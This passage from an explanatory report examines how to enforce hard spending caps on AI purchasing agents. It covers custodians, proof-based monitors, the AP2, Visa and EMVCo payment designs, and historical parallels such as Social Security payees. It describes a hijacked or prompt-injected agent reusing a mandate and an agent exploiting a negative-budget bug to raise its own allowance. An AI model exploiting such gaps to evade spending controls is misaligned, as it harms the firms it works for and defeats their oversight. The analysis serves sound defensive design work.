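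Separate caps add up. If the firm runs three agents and wants to cap their total spending at $5,000, the custodian must either keep one count for all three or divide the $5,000 among them. Currencies cause the same problem. Wang's protocol keeps a separate limit for each digital asset and does not convert between them, so $5,000 limits in two dollar-backed tokens allow $10,000 of spending.

Overlapping spending policies can also raise the cap. In Wang's protocol, an agent may have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them permits it. If the owner sets a temporary limit of $8,000 for a busy season and forgets to remove it, the ordinary $5,000 limit has no effect. Wang leaves it to the owner to avoid such policies. A cap would be safer if a payment had to satisfy every policy.

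### A small balance

The simplest hard cap is a separate prepaid account, which needs almost none of this machinery. The firm puts in, say, $5,000, gives the agent access to nothing else, and relies on the provider to refuse any payment larger than the balance. Fireblocks, a company whose systems hold digital assets for businesses, calls such a balance "a hard ceiling" on an agent's spending. It advises firms to keep the balance small, because it limits the loss even if someone takes over the computer that runs the agent or the firm's other rules are badly written.

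The ceiling disappears if the account refills automatically from a larger one, as in the last row of the table. It also fails if the provider allows an overdraft or accepts late charges that push the balance below zero, or if the agent can itself add money to the account. Even when the ceiling holds, it doesn't limit what the agent orders on credit.

Scheduled refills are safer than automatic ones, but the firm should top the account up to a fixed balance rather than add a fixed amount each time. If $1,000 is left at the end of March and the firm adds $5,000, the agent has $6,000 for April. Unused money will pile up this way, as Robert Pope's uncollected allowance did. Even if the firm only tops the account up to $5,000, the agent could spend $5,000 just before the refill and another $5,000 just after it. Fireblocks suggests combining scheduled refills with an hourly or daily spending limit,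 so that if the firm misjudges one, the other still restrains the agent.

Fireblocks' payment software can check before each payment that the account has enough money. This avoids payments that would bounce, but the company warns that it is not a spending limit. If the account held $50,000, a seller's quote of $30,000 would pass the check. A prepaid account gives the small firm a $5,000 cap only if the firm keeps no more than $5,000 in it, even when a larger balance would be more convenient.

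### Handing on part of the budget

An agent may pass some of its work to other agents. Say the purchasing agent has $2,000 left and asks one helper to buy labels and another to buy tape. If it gives both helpers that figure and each keeps its own count, they can spend $4,000 between them.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes an open-source library in which an agent that delegates gives the helper part of its own budget. If the purchasing agent gives a helper $600 of its $2,000, the library lowers the purchasing agent's allowance to $1,400, so the two together can still spend only $2,000. A helper also can't have an unlimited budget for anything that is limited for the agent above it.

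A bug in version 0.0.3 of the library undid this by accepting negative amounts. An agent with $2,000 could give a helper −$600, and its own allowance would rise to $2,600, because subtracting a negative number is adding. The same version also let agents keep running after their dollar budget had reached zero. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4. The accounting principle was sound, but the code had not checked for negative amounts, which an agent looking for a way around its cap might well try.

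Another weakness of Concordat's dollar limits is that they depend on the surrounding application to report costs accurately. The library counts the text a model processes and the tools it uses, but doesn't calculate their cost in dollars.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) tested a similar rule, that the helpers' budgets must add up to no more than the original budget, and found no violations in 50 trials with a chain of three agents. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) had used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The paper counts this as evidence that enforcement works. For a spending cap it would be a failure, since the same 40% overshoot on a $5,000 cap would cost the firm $7,000. Zhu and Wang point out that this happens because the system checks only between actions, so a single large action can exceed the budget before the system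 measures it. Placing a hold for the maximum cost before the action starts would prevent this.

Dividing the budget, unlike keeping a shared count, lets helpers spend safely after they lose contact with the ledger. Two disconnected helpers can't safely draw on the same $2,000, because neither can tell what the other has spent. Zhu and Wang prove that disconnected helpers can keep working only if each already has a share that nobody else can use. With a divided budget, however, the tape helper may run out of money while the label helper has $400 it doesn't need.

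### What a guarantee requires

The idea of a checkpoint that a program cannot avoid is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the U.S. Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study assumed that some of these users would be malicious, and proposed a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs. It required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

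For a spending cap, "tamper-proof" means that the agent can't change the limit, the record of past spending or the custodian's code. "Always invoked" means that every payment goes through the custodian. A company card number saved on a supplier's website breaks this requirement, because the agent could use it to bypass the custodian. The third requirement, that people can verify the custodian is correct, favours a short rule over a long one, since they have no grounds to rely on a custodian they can't verify.

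Anderson applied these tests to a Honeywell operating system of the time, which attack teams had repeatedly broken into. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the system suspended that restriction whenever its supervisor program acted for a user. The supervisor was therefore part of the security mechanism, and it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

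Anderson also wrote in the study that if an attack team finds no way in, the security of the system is unknown. That applies to the attacks Uchibeke replayed, none of which got past the outside check. Their failure is encouraging, but a proof would be stronger evidence, and the cap rule is simple enough to allow one.

At the start of the month, spent plus held is zero. An approval adds x to it only if the result stays within the cap. Settlement moves at most x from held to spent, and freeing a hold makes the total smaller. No sequence of requests can therefore push the total over the cap, however long it is or whoever wrote it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* connects this to real money. For each payment j, let a_j be the amount charged, u_j the limit on the credential and r_j the hold. Then

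a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j, and the sum of all r_j ≤ cap,

so the total charged can't exceed the cap. (In the paper, a hold never shrinks once it is in place. The small firm's custodian can free the unused $50 from the boxes only because the one-time card number stops working after the charge, so the supplier can't charge it again.)

The inequality a_j ≤ u_j depends on the provider honouring the credential's limit. The custodian ensures u_j ≤ r_j by placing the hold before it releases the credential, and must then apply the cap rule to the sum. The firm can inspect the custodian's program, but it has to trust the provider. Khan makes a similar reservation about budgets for model calls, since the program limits the spending that the provider reports and the bill could differ.

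A custodian can enforce the cap however the agent behaves. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for monitors in general. It assumes nothing about how the AI model behaves, but it does assume that every action goes through the monitor and that the monitor reads each action correctly. The main attraction of a custodian is that a firm can work out the most its agent can spend, even if it can't tell whether the agent is careless, gullible or hostile.

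Realistic rules are longer than the cap rule because they also cover payees, purposes and exceptions. In its experiments on general computer security, *Tether* (2026) used a policy with 24 rules and many exemptions, and the paper describes writing such policies as error-prone. To address this, it has an AI model write a proof that the policy's guarantees hold over any sequence of actions, which the proof-checking program Lean then verifies. The firm doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the proof, but someone still has to check that the proven guarantee is the one the firm wanted.

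The custodian must also be able to stop whatever it counts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that later research on monitors separates the actions they can control from those they can only observe. A custodian would usually be able to observe a bank's monthly account fee but not refuse it. If the fee is $30 and the firm wants to lose no more than $5,000, the agent's cap should be $4,970.

### Why "spend wisely" is different

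Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, concluded that a monitor limited to watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a forbidden one can enforce only "safety properties", rules that say a certain bad thing never happens. Basin et al. (2012) sum this up in two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to show whether the program has followed the rule, and a sequence that complies in the end must have complied at every point along the way.

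A running total meets both conditions, since the custodian has every number it needs when a request arrives. Refunds show why the total has to be a running one. Suppose the agent wants to order $6,000 of parts and send back $2,000 of them. The firm would finish the month at $4,000, but the custodian can't know that the agent will return anything, so it has to refuse the order. It can subtract a refund from the total once the refund arrives.

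The rule "spend wisely" fails the first condition. Suppose two firms' agents each buy $1,200 of boxes from the same supplier, but one firm is about to run out and the other has 3,000 boxes in a storeroom. The payment records are identical, so no rule based only on those records can approve one purchase and refuse the other. A custodian with access to the inventory could tell these two purchases apart, but to judge whether a purchase was wise it would also need to know about prices elsewhere, next month's orders and whether the boxes are any good, and by then it would be doing the purchasing itself.

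A custodian also can't guarantee that the firm receives what it pays for, though for a different reason. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it provides the service, but can't make the seller provide it. The custodian can partly get around this by keeping the money until the boxes arrive. *Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor which can hold an action and release it later can enforce more rules than one that must allow or refuse it immediately. Such a monitor must also tell the agent when it refuses a held action, or the agent might carry on as if the boxes were coming.

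Schneider's result implies that forbidding more actions never breaks a safety property. A custodian that refused every request would never breach the small firm's cap. The owner therefore needs to check refused purchases as well as the total, because the cap doesn't require the custodian to approve anything.

A custodian can require only a sign that a decision is wise, such as a person's approval. *Agenra* (2026), a language for rules of this kind, checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it only once, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly. Sikaroudi tested a similar rule with simulated airline customers who pressed an agent to skip the confirmation step. An ordinary agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 changed bookings without a clear "yes" in 29 of 128 runs. The same model under Concordat never did, and its success rate was not significantly different. But Concordat only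 checked for words such as "yes" in the customer's latest message, so, as Sikaroudi points out, it would have accepted "yes, but not that one".

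## Who holds spending authority over AI agents today?

A few lines of code can enforce a cap, but the payments industry hasn't settled who will run that code. The small firm can ask the same five questions about any product meant to control its agent. Who sets the limit? Who counts spending against it? Who can raise it? Are these parties separate from the agent's provider, the company that supplies the agent? Does the limit cover what the firm will owe later, or only what it pays now?

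A provider can enforce a limit well, but if a firm gets its agent and its limit from the same company, one fault or break-in there could affect both.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI's wallet has a person approve every purchase, while newer standards let a person sign a limit in advance. Tracking an agent's total spending is harder, because independent parties such as card networks usually see only some of its payments. The company best placed to see all of them is often the agent's provider.

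### A wallet that asks every time

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that both hides a user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase.

The user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the card network then supplies a payment token that replaces the card's number, security code and expiry date. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real details, so a hijacked agent can't copy them and use them elsewhere.

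The agent has no authority to spend on its own here, so the owner sets the limit one purchase at a time and has to keep track of the total. An owner who approves twenty orders of $300 has spent $6,000, even though no single order looked excessive. The owner also has to keep track of later obligations, and may not notice that the $400 on the screen is the first of twelve instalments.

OpenAI intends to change this. Steele quotes the company as expecting that users will eventually delegate purchases entirely to their agents, within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. The wallet will then need a running total, and OpenAI would be the obvious company to keep it, since a user can choose among several cards and the wallet covers all of them.

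Visa is one alternative. When it announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2026, it said that users' controls, including spending limits and required approvals, would apply to agents' transactions on its network (Schisgall, *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*). Visa is separate from OpenAI and sees every payment on its own network, so it could be a good custodian for a Visa card. But it doesn't see payments on a Mastercard, and an agent with a separate limit on each network could spend the total of those limits.

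Visa's developer guide describes a more cautious arrangement for *Intelligent Commerce*. The customer says what they want to buy, and the agent returns a list of options. The agent retrieves the tokenised card details only after the customer has picked one.

A firm that wants an independent total now could get a rough one from a credit card with a $5,000 limit, used only for the agent's purchases. The issuing bank, which has no connection to the agent's provider, counts the charges and can refuse any that would exceed the limit. The limit applies to the unpaid balance rather than to monthly spending, so paying off the card halfway through the month makes room for another $5,000. Banks also sometimes raise a good customer's limit without being asked. Still, a credit card may be the simplest option for a firm with one agent and a patient owner.

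Another way to get separation is to buy the wallet from a company that didn't make the agent. In July 2026, the payments company MoonPay announced PayBox, a wallet that connects to either Claude or ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that it can book flights, reserve restaurant tables and shop on Amazon. A wallet like this could count an agent's purchases independently, but it would also need to enforce a limit on the total, because a separate wallet that paid every request would not be a useful custodian.

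### Five roles in one protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, a set of rules that agents, shops and payment companies can follow to prove what a user has authorised. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups are continuing to develop the standard.

AP2's security section assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on signed documents and ordinary code to limit the damage.

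The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | For the small firm | What it has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The purchasing agent | It doesn't use one authorisation for several orders |
| Trusted surface | A wallet app on the owner's phone | The owner has seen and approved the authorisation |
| Credential provider | The company that supplies the card token | The owner's limits permit this payment |
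| Merchant | The packaging supplier | The owner's limits permit these goods |
| Merchant payment processor | The supplier's card processor | The token is for this order |

If a card network takes part, it must also check the payment. The trusted surface can't use a language model. The other parties may use one to communicate, but ordinary code must do the checking.

The authorisations, called mandates, are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the network and the payment processor. Either kind can be open, which sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, or closed, which approves one particular order.

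Suppose the owner wants boxes by Friday, from either of two suppliers, for no more than $1,200. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that lists the suppliers and acceptable products, and an open payment mandate that sets the $1,200 maximum. The owner reads both in the wallet app and approves them with a fingerprint, and the app signs them. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the matching private key.

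The owner no longer needs to be present. The agent fills a cart at one supplier for $1,150, and the supplier signs a record of it. The agent then signs two closed mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Each contains a short code computed from the signed cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the open one and releases a token. The supplier compares the closed and open mandates for the goods, and its processor checks that the token matches the order. All parties receive signed receipts.

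If the owner is present, they approve the finished cart directly, without an open mandate. If the owner is absent, the merchant can refuse the agent's approval and ask for the owner's when the request is too vague or includes a limit the merchant can't check.

This is a strong design for a single purchase. Even if the agent picks the worse supplier, it can't spend $4,000 or buy televisions, as long as the other parties do their checks. A party that doesn't recognise a type of limit must treat that limit as failed, which is the safe default.

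### Using one mandate twice

Now suppose an attacker hijacks the agent after the owner has signed. The agent fills a $1,150 cart at each of the two suppliers and signs a closed mandate for each. Each order fits the owner's limits. Neither supplier knows about the other, so both can approve, and the firm pays $2,300 on an authorisation for $1,200.

AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for preventing this. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present it again unless it gets a receipt showing that the first attempt failed.

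That seems a strange place to put the duty in a protocol that classes agents as potential attackers. It makes more sense if the "shopping agent" includes ordinary code around the language model. AP2 suggests that such code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's private key, and requires that the model be unable to tamper with the receipts. (One sentence gives the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which elsewhere in the document means the language model. This is probably a slip.)

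Code of this kind could stop a hijacked model from ordering twice, much like the custodian in the previous section. But it is part of the shopping agent's role, so the agent's provider would normally run it, unless the provider hired another company to.

The rule for the independent parties is weaker. Under AP2, credential providers, networks and processors "MAY reject" overlapping mandates or cancel tokens they have already issued, so they can also choose not to. If the firm's credential provider rejects overlapping mandates, the second order fails whatever the agent does. The owner should find out whether it does before signing anything, since two providers could both comply with AP2 and differ on this.

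### Who counts a monthly budget?

An owner may want an agent to reuse a mandate, for example to approve $5,000 for a month of orders without signing again for each one. The payment mandate allows this with a recurrence limit, which sets how often the agent may reuse it, and a budget, which sets the total it may spend.

The budget rule is sound. The new amount plus all amounts on earlier closed mandates must not exceed the maximum. The verifier must add the new amount to the total once it approves the payment, so the total includes payments that haven't settled yet.

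AP2 says that evaluating the budget "requires tracking the total amount spent", but it does not assign that job to any one party. The credential provider and the network, where there is one, must each check every limit in the payment mandate, which implies that each keeps its own count. The agent must also store its receipts and narrow its own authority as it uses that authority up.

An agent can exceed its budget when providers count spending separately and no independent party sees all of it. In one of AP2's examples, a mandate allows payment either by card or through UPI, India's system for instant bank transfers. Suppose the budget is $1,000 and a different provider handles each method. If each provider counts only the payments it handles, the agent can spend $2,000 while both follow the rule. A single wallet that provided both methods could avoid this, as could an owner who allowed only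 one.

The recurrence limit is also easy to misread. The "monthly" setting controls the time between payments and does not renew the budget each month. If an owner pairs it with a $5,000 budget, reasonably expecting $5,000 a month, the agent can buy only once a month, and the $5,000 has to last as long as the mandate does. To cap spending at $5,000 a month, the firm should choose "on demand", set the budget to $5,000, and have the mandate expire at the end of the month, then sign a new one for the next month.

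Two other details could accidentally raise the cap. The budget counts only what the agent spends under that mandate, so a second mandate adds to the first while both are valid. The specification also defines the maximum for one payment in cents but illustrates it with 100.50, apparently in dollars. A program that read 120,000 cents as dollars would raise the limit on the boxes from $1,200 to $120,000. A later version can easily fix this.

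AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, and its sample mandates expire after an hour. This protects well against theft, but a monthly budget needs an authorisation that stays valid for a month, which gives a hijacker much longer to exploit it.

### Who can sign, and what the limits leave out

Anyone who can produce a new mandate can raise the limit. AP2 describes two ways to decide whom to trust with signing mandates. In the first, an outside issuer, which could be the firm's bank, gives the owner a digital credential that the owner's wallet uses to sign. In the second, the agent's provider shows the owner the mandate on the provider's own screen and signs it with the provider's own key. The provider must keep the agent from accessing that key, but everyone else must trust the provider that the owner agreed.

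The second arrangement is simpler because the owner needs no credential, and it is probably fine for small purchases such as socks. For a $5,000 monthly budget, the first protects the firm much better, because a fault at the agent's provider couldn't by itself raise the limit.

AP2 doesn't require even that much separation, since its specification allows a single entity to play several roles, or all of them. One company could supply the agent, show the mandate to the owner, sign it, issue the payment token and own the shop. It would have to carry out every role's checks, but no outsider would be involved to notice if it didn't. Whether an AP2 purchase has an independent custodian therefore depends on who fills the roles, which the owner can't learn from an "AP2-compatible" label.

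The specification also gives no rules for delegation between agents, though it mentions that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another. If the purchasing agent uses a helper to buy the labels, AP2 provides no standard way to give the helper $600 and subtract that amount from the purchasing agent's budget.

Commitments are the larger gap. The payment mandate can limit the payee, payment method, amount, date, frequency and total, but none of these limits covers what the firm will owe after the purchase. The budget would count only the first $400 of the design software in the first month's example. AP2 lets people define new limits, so someone could write one that bars contracts longer than a month. But merchants must refuse limits they don't recognise, so the agent could use that mandate only with merchants that support the new limit.

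AP2's privacy rules also affect commitments. The supplier gets the checkout mandate, which covers the goods, while the budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. This helps the firm bargain, since a supplier that knew the firm would pay $1,200 might not offer $1,150. It also means a supplier shipping on credit wouldn't ordinarily learn about the cap from AP2.

### Why a signature can't count

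Mastercard introduced a related framework, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. Mastercard developed it with Google and aligned it with AP2, according to The Paypers. Verifiable Intent combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent, and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The consumer must first confirm their intent biometrically, according to the FIDO Alliance. Consumers, merchants and card issuers can consult the record if they later disagree about a purchase.

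The framework could matter to firms as well as shoppers. Fortune (2026) reports that Mastercard plans to let agents buy services for businesses, and gives the example of a coffee shop authorising an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch.

A record of this kind is good evidence of what the limit was. Enforcing a limit on many purchases requires something more, as an example in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* shows. A consumer lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase is $70, the next two are also acceptable, and the fourth exceeds the limit. With invented amounts for the later purchases, the month might look like this:

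| Shop | Amount | Total for the month |
|---|---|---|
| First | $70 | $70 |
| Second | $90 | $160 |
| Third | $85 | $245 |
| Fourth | $80 | $325 |

The fourth shop has done nothing wrong. It sees a valid card and a genuine, signed limit of $300, and $80 is well under that. The signature proves that the consumer agreed to $300 and that nobody has changed the figure since. It can't show how much the agent has spent, because the spending happened after the consumer signed.

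Somebody other than the agent has to keep the running total, because a dishonest agent asked to show its earlier receipts to each new shop would leave some out. Somebody also has to check the total before each payment.

EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has proposed a way to do this. Its draft framework of 1 September 2026 introduces "Intent Services", a shared layer in which payment companies could register, look up and update what a consumer has authorised. EMVCo (2026) says that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a shared "state" that persists across the companies involved, and presents the idea as a complement to Verifiable Intent. In the groceries example, the fourth shop's payment company could look up the mandate, see that the consumer has $55 left, and refuse the $80.

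Like any custodian, the service would also have to place a hold as part of each check. It would add little independence if the agent's provider ran it, but a card network or a bank would be separate from most agents' providers.

The draft covers only part of the small firm's problem. EMVCo says its work centres on consumers who let agents pay by card. Intent Services would cover the grocery purchase, but probably not a bank transfer to a parts supplier or parts ordered on 60 days' credit.

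They would help with one kind of later obligation, an agent's repeat purchases. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to keep ordering dog food for no more than $80 a month, or to renew software unless the price rises by more than 10%. The agent decides when to buy, and the customer may later change or withdraw the instruction, so a shop needs the current version. A total is also useful because the software rule would allow five renewals that each raised the price by exactly 10%, taking a $400 subscription to $644.

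The comment period closed on 30 September. Two days later, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described Intent Services as proposed, and a later news search found no further announcement from EMVCo. Nobody has to adopt them. So the card industry has described the shared counter it needs but doesn't yet have one the small firm can use.

Customers would probably welcome some caution from the industry. The October article also reports a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

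### Sellers that refuse agents

Sellers also have authority, because they can refuse to deal with an agent at all. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, from shopping on its site. In November, United Airlines announced a policy restricting agents' access to its website and apps, including access through travel agencies and other intermediaries. OpenAI published guidance for businesses alongside its wallet, partly to persuade them to give agents access.

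Blocking is a crude control for the firm that deploys the agent. A seller that blocks the agent stops all of the firm's spending there, even on purchases that the firm has approved and that fit under its cap. If the seller admits the agent, it has no reason to enforce the firm's limit. The seller also acts in its own interest, so it isn't a custodian.

Blocking an agent from a site could weaken a cap. If the agent can't get in through an approved payment system, its owner may be tempted to give it an ordinary login with a saved card, which would bypass the custodian. It would be better to have a human buy from that supplier.

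### Which arrangements have an independent custodian?

The clearest example among the products is the small prepaid account that Fireblocks recommends. Fireblocks is separate from the companies that make the leading AI models. But these accounts hold digital assets, which a packaging supplier may well not accept. A credit card with a low limit is less exact but works at more shops, and the issuing bank is just as independent.

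AP2 could support a better arrangement than either. The owner would sign with a credential from a bank, allow only one payment method, and choose a credential provider that tracks total spending and rejects overlapping mandates. That provider would be a full custodian because it would be separate from the agent and able to refuse a payment. But the firm has to arrange this itself, because AP2 also allows the agent's provider to do everything.

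ChatGPT Wallet is safer than most of these against an agent acting alone, because the agent has no spending authority and can't pay without the user. A firm that wants to stop reviewing every order will have to wait for OpenAI's delegated limits, and should then ask who tracks spending against them.

None of these arrangements would reliably have caught the $7,400 that the firm still owed at the end of the first month in the example. The draft Intent Services might track the software instalments if the agent renewed them each month, but they would not track the binding 12-month contract or the parts bought on credit.

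| System | Who sets the limit? | Who counts? | Who can raise it? | Separate from the agent's provider? | Later obligations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user, for each purchase | The user | The user | The user and card network are, but the wallet isn't | Only if the user notices them |
| Visa's controls for OpenAI agents | The user | Visa could, for its own network | The user | Yes, if Visa counts | No, they cover transactions |
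| Credit card with a low limit | The bank | The bank | The bank | Yes | No |
| Fireblocks prepaid account | The firm, by funding it | The balance does it | The firm, or an automatic refill | Yes | No |
| AP2 v0.2 | The user, by signing a mandate | No single party | Whoever can sign a new mandate | Depends on who fills the roles | No |
| Verifiable Intent | The consumer | It keeps a record, not a count | The consumer, with new instructions | Merchants and card issuers can check the record | No |
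| EMVCo Intent Services (draft) | The consumer | A shared service | The consumer | Depends on who runs it | Recurring card purchases only |

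## Have independent custodians held limits in other fields?

Most payment systems for AI agents are too new to have much of a record, but people have held money for one another for far longer, and regulators have required automatic limits on trading programs since 2011. Two of the best-known cases, Barings and FTX, show what can happen when the party that spends also controls the limit.

### Social Security's representative payees

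The US has an arrangement like Bill's on a national scale. When the Social Security Administration (SSA) decides someone can't manage their own benefits, it appoints a representative payee to receive the money for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025), about 5.7 million payees managed $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people in the 2024 fiscal year. That comes to about $880 a month per person. Just over half of the beneficiaries were children.

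The payee must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs, such as food, rent and medical care, and save the rest. Relatives serve as payees for over 85% of these beneficiaries. SSA checks people who apply to be payees for serious convictions and past misuse, and generally turns away anyone to whom the beneficiary owes money. Most payees need no training and can't charge a fee.

A payee misuses the money by spending it on something other than the beneficiary, stealing it, or taking an unauthorised fee. SSA looks for misuse mainly through a yearly accounting form, which spouses and custodial parents don't have to file. It also arranges site visits to certain payees every three or four years and hears complaints.

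These checks found very little misuse, and SSA's official figure was less than 0.01%. But in 2000 a television programme reported that one payee had misused $213,000 belonging to 146 people. The resulting scandal led Congress to order a study, according to the Social Security Advisory Board's *The Representative Payee Program* (2010).

For that study, *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007), a National Research Council committee surveyed more than 5,000 payees and about 2,500 of their beneficiaries. The findings were mostly favorable. Almost 95% of beneficiaries were satisfied with their payee, and 86% of payees were in touch with their beneficiaries at least once a week.

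The committee looked for misuse by identifying characteristics that misusers tend to have, picking payees who had them, and sending an auditor and a social scientist to interview each one. Of 76 payees, 16 were misusing the money and another 17 might have been. The committee estimated that about 40,000 payees had a similar profile and that an investigation would find about 7,000 misusers among them. Those 7,000 would be about 0.2% of the 3.5 million payees the study covered, at least 20 times the official misuse rate.

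The true rate could be higher still, because the 0.2% leaves out any misuser who didn't fit the profile. The study also excluded larger organisations and those that charge fees. (The 16 out of 76 says nothing about payees in general, since the committee chose those 76 for looking suspicious.)

SSA's inspector general had audited small random samples of payees and found no misuse. That isn't surprising, because if 0.2% of payees misuse benefits, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of including none of them. The accounting form was no better at detecting misuse, because SSA accepted it as long as total spending roughly matched total benefits. The committee called this monitoring an "empty threat", since payees could easily learn that SSA would accept plausible figures.

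A deployer could make the same mistake with a custodian. If the owner of the small firm checks ten random payments a month, they will probably miss the one that went to a fake supplier. They would do better to check new payees, repeated amounts and changed bank details.

In 2019 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found another weakness when it reviewed organisations that act as payees for nearly a million people. The accounting form still didn't fully show whether an organisation pooled its beneficiaries' money in collective accounts, where one person's overspending can come out of another's money without changing the total much.

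In 2025, the Social Security Administration's inspector general reported the opposite failure. SSA had withheld people's benefits while it looked for a payee, and then never paid them. The auditors identified 42 people who were owed a total of $185,267, about $4,400 each, and estimated that everyone else affected was owed $10.7 million. One cause was that SSA's alerts left out people whose payee had died. A firm would presumably notice sooner if its custodian shut down, but it should still decide in advance who could then release the money.

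All of these figures measure whether the custodian is honest and whether the money arrives, not whether a payee keeps the beneficiary from overspending. Auditors have found some "conduit" payees, who steal nothing but pass on the whole benefit with no instructions, so they don't limit what the beneficiary spends.

### Holding the money of people with addictions

Some researchers have tested whether a payee changes what people do with their money. *A Systematic Review of Health Outcomes Associated With Provision of Representative Payee Services* lists many such studies, and their results conflict. In Chicago, Conrad and colleagues ran a randomised trial that referred 94 veterans to a payee service that coordinated with their clinic and gave 90 others ordinary case management. After a year, the veterans in the payee group reported fewer drinks, fewer months of drug use and less mismanagement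 of money. But some veterans in that group never got a payee and some in the comparison group did, so it's hard to attribute the differences to the payee alone.

Several larger studies without random assignment, including one of 1,457 homeless people with serious mental illness, found no link between having a payee and drug or alcohol use. These studies are weak evidence against payees, since people often get a payee because they are spending their benefits on drugs.

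The psychiatrist Marc Rosen and colleagues tested a more direct version, which they called the advisor-teller money manager. A staff member offers to keep the patient's chequebook, bank card or cash (the "teller" role), and also helps with a monthly budget and links spending to treatment (the "advisor" role).

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Money Management-Based Substance Use Intervention*, Rosen, Carroll, Rosenheck and colleagues (2009) assigned 44 veterans to a money manager and 41 to a budgeting workbook with some help filling it in. All had recently spent at least $100 on alcohol, cocaine or cannabis. Three quarters of the money-manager group handed over a chequebook at some point during the 36 weeks.

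Having a money manager made little difference to the main results. The money-manager group reported abstinence from alcohol and cocaine in 88% of observations, compared with 86% for the workbook group. Their urine tests were free of cocaine 92% of the time, compared with 88%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the amount the two groups spent on drugs and alcohol didn't differ over time either. Scores for the severity of drug and alcohol problems improved more with a money manager. So did the test results of the 37 veterans who mainly used cocaine, but the researchers decided to look at that subgroup only after the fact.

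Many veterans in both groups were already abstinent, which left little room for improvement. The manager was also a weak custodian. The veterans could ask for their chequebooks back, and six took them back for good. The manager encouraged anyone who wanted unbudgeted money to wait two working days, but only five of the 44 ever agreed to wait even one. For the other 39, the manager kept the chequebook safe but didn't limit what they spent.

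A second trial, at a community mental health centre, had better results. It compared 47 patients who had a money manager with 43 who had a workbook, and this time patients could deposit their funds in an account that only the therapist could use. The money-manager group had significantly more cocaine-free tests over time and was less likely to report buying drugs or alcohol. Alcohol use didn't change, perhaps because heavy drinking costs less than heavy cocaine use.

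Holding the patients' money may not be what helped them. Within the money-manager group, patients who deposited funds did no better than those who didn't. The group also attended 22.5 sessions on average, compared with 3 for the workbook group, so the extra attention could explain the result. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a review of ways to make people less impatient, describes an analysis by Black and Rosen in which cocaine abstinence held steady with a money manager and fell without one. The benefit may therefore have been in preventing a decline.

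The trials can't settle whether holding patients' money changed their total spending or only shifted it to credit, because the main outcomes were drug and alcohol use, and a patient who can't reach his cash may be able to borrow. The veterans' median debt at the start was $3,997, about six times their median monthly income of $655, so many of them clearly knew how to borrow. Holding a patient's chequebook doesn't prevent new debts, and a cap on payments doesn't stop an AI agent from ordering parts on credit.

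There is little other evidence. A review of financial help for people with mental illness or addictions found only four randomised trials, according to PsyPost.

### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

Automated trading is a closer match for an AI agent, since a program places the orders and can place them very fast. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker must check orders before they reach the market. Its controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset total. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer can't loosen its own limit.

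A broker handling a customer's trades resembles a spendthrift trustee because it is a separate party that can refuse them. But when the broker's own software goes wrong, nobody outside the firm has the job of stopping it.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

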